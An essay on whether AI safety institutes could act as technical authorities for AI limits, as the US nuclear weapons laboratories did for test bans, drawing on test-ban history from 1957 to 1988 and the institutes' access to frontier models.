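# AI Safety Institutes and the Arms-Control Role of the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

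## What arms control needs from a technical authority

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise the state on their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States and several other countries followed. The institutes are young and mostly small, and they have not yet had a treaty to work on. But if governments agree to limit AI, someone in each country will have to assess what a proposed limit would achieve and whether the country could accept it. In the United States, scientists at three government-owned weapons laboratories have long done this for nuclear testing. During and after the Cold War, presidents and senators judged proposals to restrict testing largely by what these scientists told them.

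A technical authority is a body whose judgement on a technical matter leaders and legislators treat as final, or as very hard to overrule. The nuclear weapons laboratories were one. Whether the AI institutes could become one is a separate question from whether that would make agreements on AI easier or harder to reach, because the laboratories used their authority against some agreements as well as for others.

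### The weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was founded in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Sandia split off from it in 1949 to engineer the non-nuclear parts of a weapon. Government Executive's *The Weapons Laboratories* (1999) lists arming mechanisms, fuses and electronics among these parts. Lawrence Livermore, in California, followed in 1952, and Washington could then put a design question to two teams. According to the National Academies' *Evolving Mission of the NNSA Laboratories*, the government wanted fresh ideas in bomb design and a competitor for Los Alamos.

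The three nuclear weapons laboratories have an unusual legal form, in which the government owns the site, buildings and equipment while an outside contractor hires the staff and runs the laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces the model to the Manhattan Project, when federal officials asked the University of California to operate Los Alamos. The telephone company AT&T ran Sandia until 1993, when the aerospace firm Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, took over. All three laboratories have always had this form, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). They are also federally funded research and development centres, or FFRDCs, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development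 Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) says are meant to meet a special, long-term research need that other arrangements would not meet as well.

The government hopes to get candid advice this way, among other things. An interviewee in Sandia Lab News described the government's request as "We want you to give us your independent technical view", free of commercial or political bias. A contractor that depends on one customer for its income has reasons to fall short of that ideal.

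The state also owned what the laboratories worked on. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 as the civilian overseer of nuclear weapons, and the same law made weapon design information secret by default, no matter who produced it. No company owned a warhead, and few outsiders could dispute a laboratory's account of one. In *The Role of the DOE Weapons Laboratories*, his written testimony to Congress as director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker (1988) described a "research-to-retirement" responsibility. Laboratory staff designed a warhead, oversaw its production, inspected it in the stockpile and helped to retire it. He added that universities were generally neither inclined nor equipped to do this kind of research.

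### The AI institutes and the models they test

An AI institute is in nearly the opposite position, because private companies own most of what it studies. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate operator. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department and is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

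Most of the work of AI safety institutes is testing, mainly of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run and study the model without its maker's help, but usually only the maker has them. Institutes therefore often rely on pre-deployment tests, in which the company lets outsiders examine a model before releasing it.

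How much outside testers can learn about a model depends on their access. At the lowest level, they send queries and read the answers, as a customer would. A company can go further by switching off the model's filters and refusals, showing testers its intermediate reasoning, or letting them retrain it to look for hidden abilities. At the highest level, testers have the model's weights and the records of how the company trained it. Queries alone can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a better prompt or a little retraining might bring the ability out.

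Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can examine them without permission. But these open models trail the frontier. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A state that relied on open models would therefore be several months behind the frontier in what it could study.

### Three test bans

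A test ban is an agreement that forbids or limits nuclear test explosions. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the partial ban, forbids them in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, caps underground tests at 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear test explosions. Spring (1999), arguing against the treaty in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* shortly before a Senate vote, stressed that it would permanently bar American tests.

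The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to check for them. Reinhardt (2014) recounts in *National Laboratory Roles Beyond Deterrence* that the original proposals covered all tests, and that the United States and Britain demanded inspections on Soviet soil to detect underground ones. Moscow refused, so the parties banned only the tests that each could detect from outside. What governments could agree to depended on what their scientists could measure. The threshold treaty posed a harder measurement problem because each party had to determine the size of an explosion, and the comprehensive treaty raised the further question of whether a country could maintain its own arsenal without ever testing a bomb.

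### Four jobs

*Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Pregenzer and Dreicer, 2009), a set of slides from Sandia and Livermore, lists what the laboratories had done for arms control since the 1960s. The laboratories judged the effect of proposed measures, built the means of checking compliance, supported negotiators and worked with foreign scientists. Hecker's testimony adds another task, reassuring the leaders who have to sign. An AI institute with comparable authority would have to do some version of each of these tasks.

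One job of a technical authority is to tell leaders what a limit would stop. A limit on nuclear testing restricts what weapons designers can learn, and judging what would be lost requires knowledge of the design work. Hecker wrote that without nuclear tests, the laboratories could not have introduced insensitive high explosives, which are far less likely to detonate in an accident and scatter plutonium. The authority also has to assess the other side's programme. Hecker warned that the Soviet Union could use underground tests to develop weapons that channel a nuclear explosion's energy in a single direction, and might be able to conceal the work entirely. For AI, the comparable task would be to say which abilities a cap on training computation would hold back, and for how long, given that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation.

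Leaders also need someone to vouch that the state can remain secure under the limit. According to Hecker, leaders' belief that the weapons will work "rests on assurances given to those leaders by scientists", not on their own technical knowledge. The directors of all three laboratories gave such an assurance in July 2010, when the Senate was considering New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear forces. They told two Senate committees that the treaty would not stop them from maintaining the stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Labs* (2010). An AI institute might have to give a broader assurance, for instance that the country could still defend its networks under a cap if a rival were cheating.

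Arms control also needs verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. For the 1963 treaty, the United States used the Vela satellites, which carried sensors from Los Alamos and Sandia, to watch for forbidden explosions without Soviet help. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the laboratories designed a monitoring system for the gates and perimeter of a missile plant and helped install it at Votkinsk in Russia. AI has no settled equivalent. A nuclear explosion gives off a flash or shakes the ground, but a training run takes place inside a data centre and can look from outside like any other heavy computing.

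The last job is staffing delegations and meeting the other side's experts. *Laboratory and arms control*, by Michael May and three colleagues, notes that American delegations often included members or advisers from Livermore, who made the technical arguments. Laboratory experts also served on inspection teams in Iraq and North Korea and contributed to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, according to an appendix by the National Academies. Reinhardt gives most weight to the personal ties that such work creates. He argues that American and Soviet scientists who had met over the threshold treaty were the people who could cooperate on securing weapons and materials when the Soviet Union fell apart. He was speaking for a laboratory, and it is hard to say how much of this cooperation would have happened without those ties. The ties also depend on political permission. Pregenzer and Dreicer record that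 a full trial of warhead monitoring with Russian military experts, planned for March 2009, was cancelled three months beforehand.

### Four conditions

An institution may be given these jobs and still be unable to do them. The laboratories' history suggests four conditions for doing them, and an AI institute may meet some but not others.

A technical authority needs first-hand knowledge before anything else. Hecker called this "nuclear competence". By his account, nobody in 1988 could design a weapon from first principles or by computer alone. Designers went back and forth between theory, calculation, laboratory experiments and nuclear tests, and scientists had to constantly adjust and interpret even the best computer codes. People who had done the work therefore held much of the knowledge. A body that tests frontier models without training any can learn a great deal about how models behave,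 but it will know less about how companies make them, which is what many conceivable limits would restrict.

That kind of knowledge takes years to build up, so an authority needs lasting funding and staff. Hecker was asking Congress for funds when he called the laboratories a "unique and fragile" technology base, but others noticed the same weakness. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats an earlier finding that the laboratories had trouble keeping their best technical people, who had attractive options in private companies and doubted the future of the weapons programme. In 1999 Los Alamos and Sandia each employed 7,000 people or more. AI institutes are far smaller, and they compete for staff with the companies whose products they test. The US centre's budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham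 warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

An authority also needs a guaranteed right to examine the technology. The weapons laboratories hardly had to think about this, because they had designed the warheads and the government owned them. The UK institute advertises "priority access to top models" and partnerships with developers, including a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. This is much better than buying a subscription, but access that depends on a company's agreement is least secure when an institute most needs it, which is when it is about to tell ministers something the company would rather they didn't hear.

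Finally, the authority needs standing with both the government and the legislature. In the United States a treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so a president who is satisfied with the technical advice must still persuade senators, including those of the other party. This is why the directors' appearance in 2010 mattered. The UK institute has at least begun to gain this standing. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of Parliament that the institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. This was a general warning, however, and nobody was asking the institute whether Britain could accept a particular limit.

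### Authority and support for agreement

A technical authority can make an agreement possible or cause it to fail, and Hecker's testimony shows both possibilities. He wrote that the laboratories had supported arms reductions for decades and were working to make the weapons programme more resilient to further limits on testing. He also warned that ending tests carried great risks, because he expected nuclear competence to erode. In the same passage he left the decision to policymakers, who would have to weigh the technical risks against the benefits they hoped to gain.

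In practice that division of labour is less clear. The laboratories' skill depended partly on testing, so they had reason to favour it both out of sincere worry about the stockpile and out of interest in their own work, and a senator could not easily tell the two motives apart. Nor could a president have the laboratories' support for a treaty carry weight without giving weight to their objections too. Their assurance about New START mattered because they could credibly have said no. A weak AI institute would have the opposite problem, because its objections would be easy to ignore and its approval would not persuade anyone who had doubts.

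### Binding limits on AI in December 2026

No international agreement in force limits how capable a frontier model anyone may build. The European Union's AI Act is the union's own law, and no rival power has accepted it as a mutual restraint.

The nearest thing to a treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but neither China nor Russia. Only the European Union has ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to Data Phoenix's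 *the council of europe opened a first ever international legally binding ai*, and the European Union is not a member state.

The United Nations has held talks for thirteen years on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that the latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one, and the parties settled for "elaborating" on a possible accord by 2028.

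The two leading AI powers have little more than a dialogue on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and reached no binding agreement on it (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has since said that the dialogue is under way (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Britain hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027.

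## The laboratories and the test ban, 1957 to 1980

Until 1958 governments could test nuclear weapons as freely as companies can now train frontier models. President Eisenhower wanted to change that. Herbert York, Livermore's first director and later the chief American negotiator on a comprehensive ban, recalled in *Interview with Herbert Frank York* (2004) that Eisenhower did not believe an enormous stockpile could be the right basis for peace, and that he turned to a test ban when wider disarmament proposals were making no progress. York said nuclear tests make "such a tremendous commotion" that a ban on them looked easier to verify than any other limit. Public fear of radioactive fallout also helped the case for a ban.

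### Clean bombs and hidden tests

Eisenhower had his own doubts about the weapons programme. In May 1957 he asked Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whether designers had begun "overrefining" their weapons, according to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957). Weeks later the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had pressed for Livermore's creation, came to the White House to argue against a halt to testing.

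DeWitt (1983), a Livermore physicist who favoured a ban, describes the case Teller and Lawrence made to Eisenhower against one. They said that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in secret, and that the United States needed more tests to develop "clean" bombs, which would produce no fallout and which the army could use on a European battlefield. They expected to have these bombs within seven years.

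The promise of a clean bomb turned the main public objection to testing into a reason for more of it. The promise was also very hard for a president to check, because he had to rely on bomb designers to judge whether such a bomb could be built. DeWitt's 1983 remark that 26 years had passed without a clean bomb is a little unfair, since some did exist. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss in 1958, described them as large and "not field weapons" in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But Teller and Lawrence had promised a battlefield version, and McCone was still citing the need for it as a reason to test.

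The visit's effect on policy is hard to isolate, but at most Teller and Lawrence delayed Eisenhower in suspending tests. *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1957) records that he approved Hardtack, the next big series of tests, in August 1957. But he attached a condition, and in the autumn of 1958 he suspended testing altogether. The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

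Their other argument, about cheating, lasted longer. In July and August 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that about 180 monitoring posts worldwide could identify most underground explosions down to roughly five kilotons. Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, recorded that Teller visited him that December and said the American delegation had "inaccurate knowledge" of how detectable underground tests were. Teller said he had warned of this in July. He was convinced that the political talks then under way in Geneva would end in an agreement very much to America's disadvantage.

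Studies from the laboratories then suggested that a country might cheat by hiding tests in underground cavities. If the cavity is large enough, the pressure on its walls is too low to crush the surrounding rock, and much less of the energy travels away as seismic waves. Physicists call this decoupling. DeWitt cites one study suggesting that a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

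The effect is real, but later estimates of what a country could hide were much smaller. By 1983 Milo Nordyke, who ran treaty verification work at Livermore, was suggesting that a ten-kiloton explosion in a large cavity might look like one of 0.2 kilotons, a reduction by a factor of 50 instead of 300. Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, two seismologists outside the laboratories, calculated that with 15 monitoring stations on Soviet soil, the largest explosion the Soviet Union could mask was two or three kilotons, but the laboratories disputed this.

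Meanwhile, the doubts had at least led to research. At a White House meeting in 1960, Eisenhower's advisers discussed Project Vela, a programme to find out how well instruments could detect underground explosions. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that Douglas Dillon, a senior diplomat, worried that the Soviet Union might break off the talks, claiming the Americans were not serious.

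### What the laboratories kept in 1963

Teller, then director of Livermore, had already sketched a limit he could accept. In the summer of 1958, he and Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission sent McCone a proposal, now in the records of the State Department (1958). One version capped the fallout that each side could release beyond its test sites. The other banned such fallout completely but would still permit underground tests. They wrote that under either version "a most powerful objection to continued testing would be removed".

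The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came close to the second version. DeWitt saw this as a victory for the laboratories. He relied on a book by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy and wanted a full ban. In Seaborg's account, both Kennedy and Khrushchev were deeply committed to ending all tests, and leading American weapons scientists worked to block them. Khrushchev evidently had similar trouble with his own weapons establishment. But the dispute over inspections on Soviet soil would have been a serious obstacle even if every American weapons scientist had supported a full ban. The laboratories made inspections seem more necessary by giving reasons to think that instruments outside the Soviet Union would miss too many tests.

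The treaty also came with promises to the laboratories. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made their support conditional on four "safeguards", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. These were an aggressive programme of underground tests, the maintenance of the weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better means of detecting foreign tests. Kennedy agreed to all four, which helped the treaty pass the Senate.

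This won consent to a limited treaty, but it also made a full ban harder to achieve, because a later president who wanted one would have to break the first promise and might seem to endanger the second. Public pressure for a full ban had also weakened. Some of its supporters had feared that ending fallout would reduce public support, and York thought that it "did greatly decrease" that support.

### Carter and the laboratory directors

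Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 determined to complete a comprehensive test ban. During his presidency the Soviet Union agreed in principle to allow unmanned seismic stations on its territory, according to *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987). This reduced an old obstacle to the ban.

In the summer of 1978 the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, whose department owned the laboratories, took Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to see Carter. The two directors argued against the treaty. DeWitt wrote that progress towards a ban stopped after this visit. He quoted an interview that Agnew gave three years later: "We influenced Carter with facts so that he did not introduce the [treaty]". Agnew added that the directors learned afterwards that Carter had been planning to introduce it.

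Agnew did not list these facts in the passage DeWitt quoted, and DeWitt could only speculate about what they were. The best guide is probably Batzel's statement in September of that year that the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing".

Agnew probably claimed too much, since the directors were far from the only opponents. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), the Chiefs told the defence secretary in March 1977 that a comprehensive ban was not in the country's interest. York recalled that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, also opposed it, and that when York sought help in the Senate he found "just not much support for a test ban out there". Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, attributed what he called the administration's cold feet to several causes,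 including doubts about ratification and vigorous lobbying by opponents of limits on the military.

Work on the treaty continued after the meeting. In July 1978 Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, wrote to Carter supporting a ban as a way to stop more countries from getting the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*. The negotiations lasted until 1980, with York leading the American team for the last part. Ronald Reagan formally abandoned them in July 1982.

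Even so, the meeting mattered. Kincade noticed that the American debate had moved from whether the United States could verify a ban to whether its own weapons would stay reliable under one. Seismologists could answer the first question in public and were making progress on it. The directors had an enormous advantage on the second, because they were responsible for the weapons and most of the evidence was secret. A president who overruled them would have had to tell the Senate that he knew better than they did.

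Carter did get contrary advice from people with comparable experience. By DeWitt's account, three men from Los Alamos wrote to Carter in August 1978. Norris Bradbury had directed the laboratory from 1945 to 1970, Carson Mark had headed its theoretical division for 26 years, and Richard Garwin had been a consultant there since 1950. They wrote that inspection and repair could keep existing weapons working without nuclear tests, as long as nobody tried to improve the weapons. They added that it was "rare to the point of non-existence" for a problem found in routine inspection to require a nuclear test to solve it.

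York also recalled that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, asked for his opinion of a letter from Bradbury and Garwin supporting a ban. He dated this to 1977, so either there was an earlier letter or his memory was a year out. He told Brown that they were right technically, but that the American defence establishment could not cope with the uncertainties that would arise. Officials would eventually "get frantic about it" and demand new tests. The arms control agency disliked this position, which was an odd one for a man who soon became the chief negotiator. But York had seen that the directors' argument could be effective even if it was wrong, because a small doubt about the weapons could be enough when it came from the people responsible for them.

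### Did weapons need testing to stay reliable?

Congress later put this question to Livermore directly, and got two opposite answers from the same laboratory.

In March 1987 five members of the House of Representatives and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Batzel in a letter to make Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who doubted the need for tests, available to study the record of past warhead problems. Kidder was to assess whether these problems showed that tests were necessary, or whether inspection, non-nuclear experiments and rebuilding old designs would be enough. Batzel agreed and gave Kidder access to the record. He also had George Miller, who ran Livermore's defence programmes, prepare a separate report.

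Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, answered that tests were necessary. They reported that a third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that testing had revealed the problem in three quarters of those cases. Each time, the designers had believed the weapon was reliable when it entered service.

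Their most striking case was the W80, the warhead of an air-launched cruise missile. When the weapon was ready for deployment, designers tested it at the lowest temperature it would have to withstand. A thermonuclear weapon has two stages, and the first, the primary, has to explode strongly enough to ignite the second. The W80's primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the second stage. Neither non-nuclear experiments at the same temperature nor computer models had revealed a problem. The designers changed the warhead and a second cold test succeeded, but in 1987 they still could not reproduce the earlier failure from basic physics.

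Miller and his colleagues accepted that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test. When parts of the W58 warhead corroded, for example, designers relied on calculations and on their experience with a similar problem in another weapon. But like Hecker, Miller and his colleagues expected such experience to fade without tests. Judging by the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, they thought this might take as little as three to five years.

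Kidder's review, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, covered much of the same history. He examined 14 problem designs that opponents of a ban often cited, and concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to keeping the stockpile of 1987 reliable. He found that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence and were robust enough to be rebuilt without proof tests. He thought this would take preparation, and recommended a funded programme to secure the necessary materials and make the country ready to maintain its weapons without tests.

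Both sides therefore agreed that serious problems had occurred but disagreed about what they implied for the future. Some figures in Livermore's official report support Kidder's case. Four of the 24 designs in the stockpile in 1961 had problems that only tests could resolve, and so did five of the ten added by 1964. Most of the troubled designs were therefore more than twenty years old by the time of the report, and Miller and his colleagues acknowledged that engineers had long since resolved the early problems. Some of these problems resulted from the moratorium itself, during which seven new designs had entered the stockpile. A country that stopped introducing new designs when it stopped testing would avoid problems of that kind.

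The W80 showed that a new warhead could fail under conditions in which nobody had yet tested it. That is a good reason not to deploy new designs under a test ban, but it is much weaker evidence that a proven warhead will stop working.

Miller and his colleagues had a stronger argument about rebuilding warheads. They argued that exact copies are impossible because suppliers close, materials change and no specification covers everything a skilled worker does. The W68, a rebuilt submarine missile warhead, had a lower yield in a test than experienced designers had predicted. So did the W84, a cruise missile warhead. Miller and his colleagues could not explain either shortfall. If engineers could miss something important in recent, well-documented weapons, Kidder's confidence in rebuilt ones was at least open to question.

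Later experience has supported Kidder's conclusion more than Miller's. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992, and in 2012 the National Research Council described its predecessors ten years earlier as quite positive about maintaining the stockpile without tests, provided that the laboratories kept up the necessary skills and inspections. Miller has since changed his advice, and in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) he concluded that tests are "not currently required". He wrote that much of the 1987 evidence concerned early problems that are extremely unlikely to recur, which is close to what Kidder had said at the time. He also wrote that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", because there were never enough tests, and that certification had always been a matter of expert judgement.

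But Miller did not say his earlier warning had been wrong. He credited three decades of stockpile stewardship, which replaced testing with experiments and computation, using computers ten million times more powerful than before. Kidder had also asked for a preparatory programme, but a much smaller one. Because the weapons have stayed reliable with all this spending, nobody knows whether they would have done so under the cheaper arrangements that Carter might have had in 1978.

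The underlying disagreement was about how much confidence in the weapons was enough. A 1980 report by Joseph Landauer of Livermore, which DeWitt quotes, warned that Soviet weapons might decay more slowly than American ones. The Soviet weapons were generally heavier and perhaps simpler, so they might also be easier to rebuild. York thought this kind of worry missed the point of deterrence. He said that nothing the United States could do would persuade an enemy that American bombs did not work.

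### Expertise and self-interest

The simplest defence of the laboratories is that they knew things other people did not. Nobody outside the weapons programme could have discovered the W80's failure, and a president deciding whether to give up testing needed to hear about such cases. York thought his old colleagues exaggerated, but he rejected the idea that they were ill-informed or evil. He said they reasoned from the worst case because they were responsible for national security in a lawless world.

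In the early 1980s a newspaper column, drawing on secret White House documents, reported that the Soviet Union had repeatedly broken the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. This claim would have helped opponents of a further ban, including the laboratories. But Michael May, a senior figure at Livermore, wrote in a letter of December 1982 that classified studies had found no evidence of cheating. DeWitt, a critic of the laboratories' policy, gave his colleagues credit for honesty on this point.

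DeWitt's complaint was about the laboratories' stake in testing. A treaty forbidding explosions above one kiloton, he wrote, would put them "effectively out of business". General William Hoover, who oversaw the weapons programme at the Department of Energy, had jokingly described the programme to a friendly congressional subcommittee as a corporation with about 35,000 employees and a "product line" of warheads, and invited the members to think of themselves as its board of directors. He also testified, "We think we need to increase the level of underground testing." Livermore alone had more than 7,000 employees and a proposed budget of $584 million for 1984.

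New projects strengthened that interest. In 1982 Teller reportedly met Reagan to promote weapons such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and to ask for $200 million a year. These weapons would take many years of tests to develop, so each project added a reason to postpone a ban. Miller and his colleagues wrote in 1987 that most of Livermore's extra money for testing had gone to such projects, leaving less for research on the physics of existing weapons.

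Critics also made the more serious accusation that the laboratories deliberately designed weapons that would need constant testing. DeWitt thought instead that designers had produced efficient but delicate weapons because they had never seriously had to plan for a ban. After about 240 faculty members wrote to the president of the University of California, which managed Los Alamos and Livermore, a university advisory committee investigated. Kiernan's *Weapons Researchers* reported that the committee found no evidence for the accusation and called the weapons "remarkably robust".

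The committee's explanation is plausible, although the university had its own stake in the laboratories and had refused a few years earlier to let the same committee examine whether tests were necessary. The armed services set the requirements and put size, weight and yield ahead of ease of rebuilding, which they added only in 1982 and did not rank. Designers could have made tougher warheads if someone had asked for them, but the weapons would have been heavier and the missiles more expensive. York blamed this partly on supporters of a ban. He said they opposed letting the laboratories redesign the bombs to be more robust because they did not trust the laboratories to limit themselves to that.

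Self-interest is a weak guide to which technical claims are true. In 2025 Mark Schneider, an advocate of renewed testing, also accused the laboratories of self-interest, but in favour of stewardship, the programme that replaced testing. He wrote that "vested interests have developed at the labs" and that the yearly certification of the weapons had become partly political. The laboratories depended on testing in 1978 and depend on stewardship now, and in both periods their leaders' advice has matched the programme that paid for their work. That is a reason to seek a second opinion, but finding out whether the advice was right still requires examining the warheads.

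### Who could answer the laboratories

The United States had people who could challenge the laboratories' judgment because the government had employed them for decades. Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years, so the laboratories could not dismiss him as an amateur. Mark and Garwin also had long experience of the weapons programme, and Kidder and DeWitt were still on Livermore's staff when they disagreed with its director. Those with clearances could read the secret record, and they knew enough to tell a dangerous fault from a routine one.

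Earthquakes can be studied openly, so outsiders such as Sykes, at Columbia University, and Evernden, at the US Geological Survey, could also use public seismology to challenge the claims about hidden tests. There was no comparable public science of the inside of a warhead. The only useful critics on that subject were people who already had access to the government's secret information, and they could not publish much of their evidence.

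Kidder needed someone to make the laboratories cooperate. He first tried the University of California, asking its advisory committee in February 1982 to examine the conflicting claims about reliability. The university declined after months of prodding. He got his official review five years later because members of Congress asked for him by name and because the records they wanted him to see were in a government laboratory.

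Legislators would find it harder to get a second opinion on an AI institute's advice. Most people with comparable experience of frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. A critic inside the institute could question its tests, but would often have no more access to the model than the colleagues who ran them.

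## American and Soviet weapons designers measure each other's tests, 1988

In the late 1980s the weapons laboratories helped bring a limit on nuclear testing into force. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the US Senate had never approved it. Both countries said they were observing its 150-kiloton cap. Jimmy Carter set the treaty aside to pursue a full ban. The Reagan administration then argued that nobody could measure Soviet tests well enough to know whether Moscow was complying.

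*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the arms control agency recommended a cap of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, insisted on at least 150. Seismologists did not choose the final figure of 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these caps, but the highest disturbed the American weapons programme least.

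### Estimating a yield from far away

A seismologist estimates the yield of a distant test in two steps. The first is to measure the waves that reach stations around the world and average them into a magnitude. The second is to convert the magnitude into kilotons, using a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

A and B come from past explosions of known yield, and the correction accounts for the rock under the test site. The American formula relied on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through more easily, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The correction can be large. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

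In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. A year later its scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. This made legal tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" cheating. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for the geology.

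Even with the right correction, some random error remains. The State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that if a test has a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 estimates out of 100 will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A reading of 150 is also consistent with a true yield anywhere in that range. Defence Department witnesses stressed the upper figure of 300 kilotons, which is twice the legal limit.

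But the yields in that range are not equally likely, and a country that wanted to cheat could not control the measurement error. A 300-kiloton test would have one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. Lamb (1988) calculated in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that two such tests would have one chance in 1,600 of both passing as legal if the errors were independent. Small violations were easier to hide. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less about one time in five. Seismologists could therefore be confident of noticing a series of large violations, but not an occasional small one.

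Seismic estimates of yield could also be more accurate than a factor of two. Different kinds of seismic wave give separate estimates, and combining three independent ones reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5. Lamb expected it to fall to 1.3 once someone had calibrated the Soviet site by recording explosions of known yield there. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of this data, but only upon ratification, and doubts about measurement were now the official reason for not ratifying.

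### A cable beside the bomb

Reagan wanted to measure Soviet tests on site, and in 1984 he proposed at the United Nations that each side use CORRTEX, a technique that Los Alamos had been developing since 1975. Crews drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from the wave's speed if they know how the surrounding rock behaves.

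The administration said the cable method would reduce the uncertainty in yield estimates to a factor of 1.3. That accuracy depended on careful preparation, because misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. It also depended on detailed knowledge of the site, which would have improved seismic estimates too. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the cable method would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

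Weapons designers had a third method, analysing the radioactive debris. But debris can reveal how a bomb was designed, so negotiators did not usually consider this method, Lamb noted. The cable was a compromise between accuracy and secrecy, but it still required each country to let the other's weapons scientists work within metres of a live bomb.

### Nevada and Semipalatinsk

Talks opened in Geneva in 1986. The Soviets proposed seismic methods, and the Americans proposed the cable. Don Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist who had helped develop the cable, recalled in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) that the two delegations did little for a year and a half but look at each other across the table. The foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, intervened in September 1987. By December they had agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would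 explode one bomb at its own site while both measured the yield. Soviet and American participants have each claimed credit for the idea.

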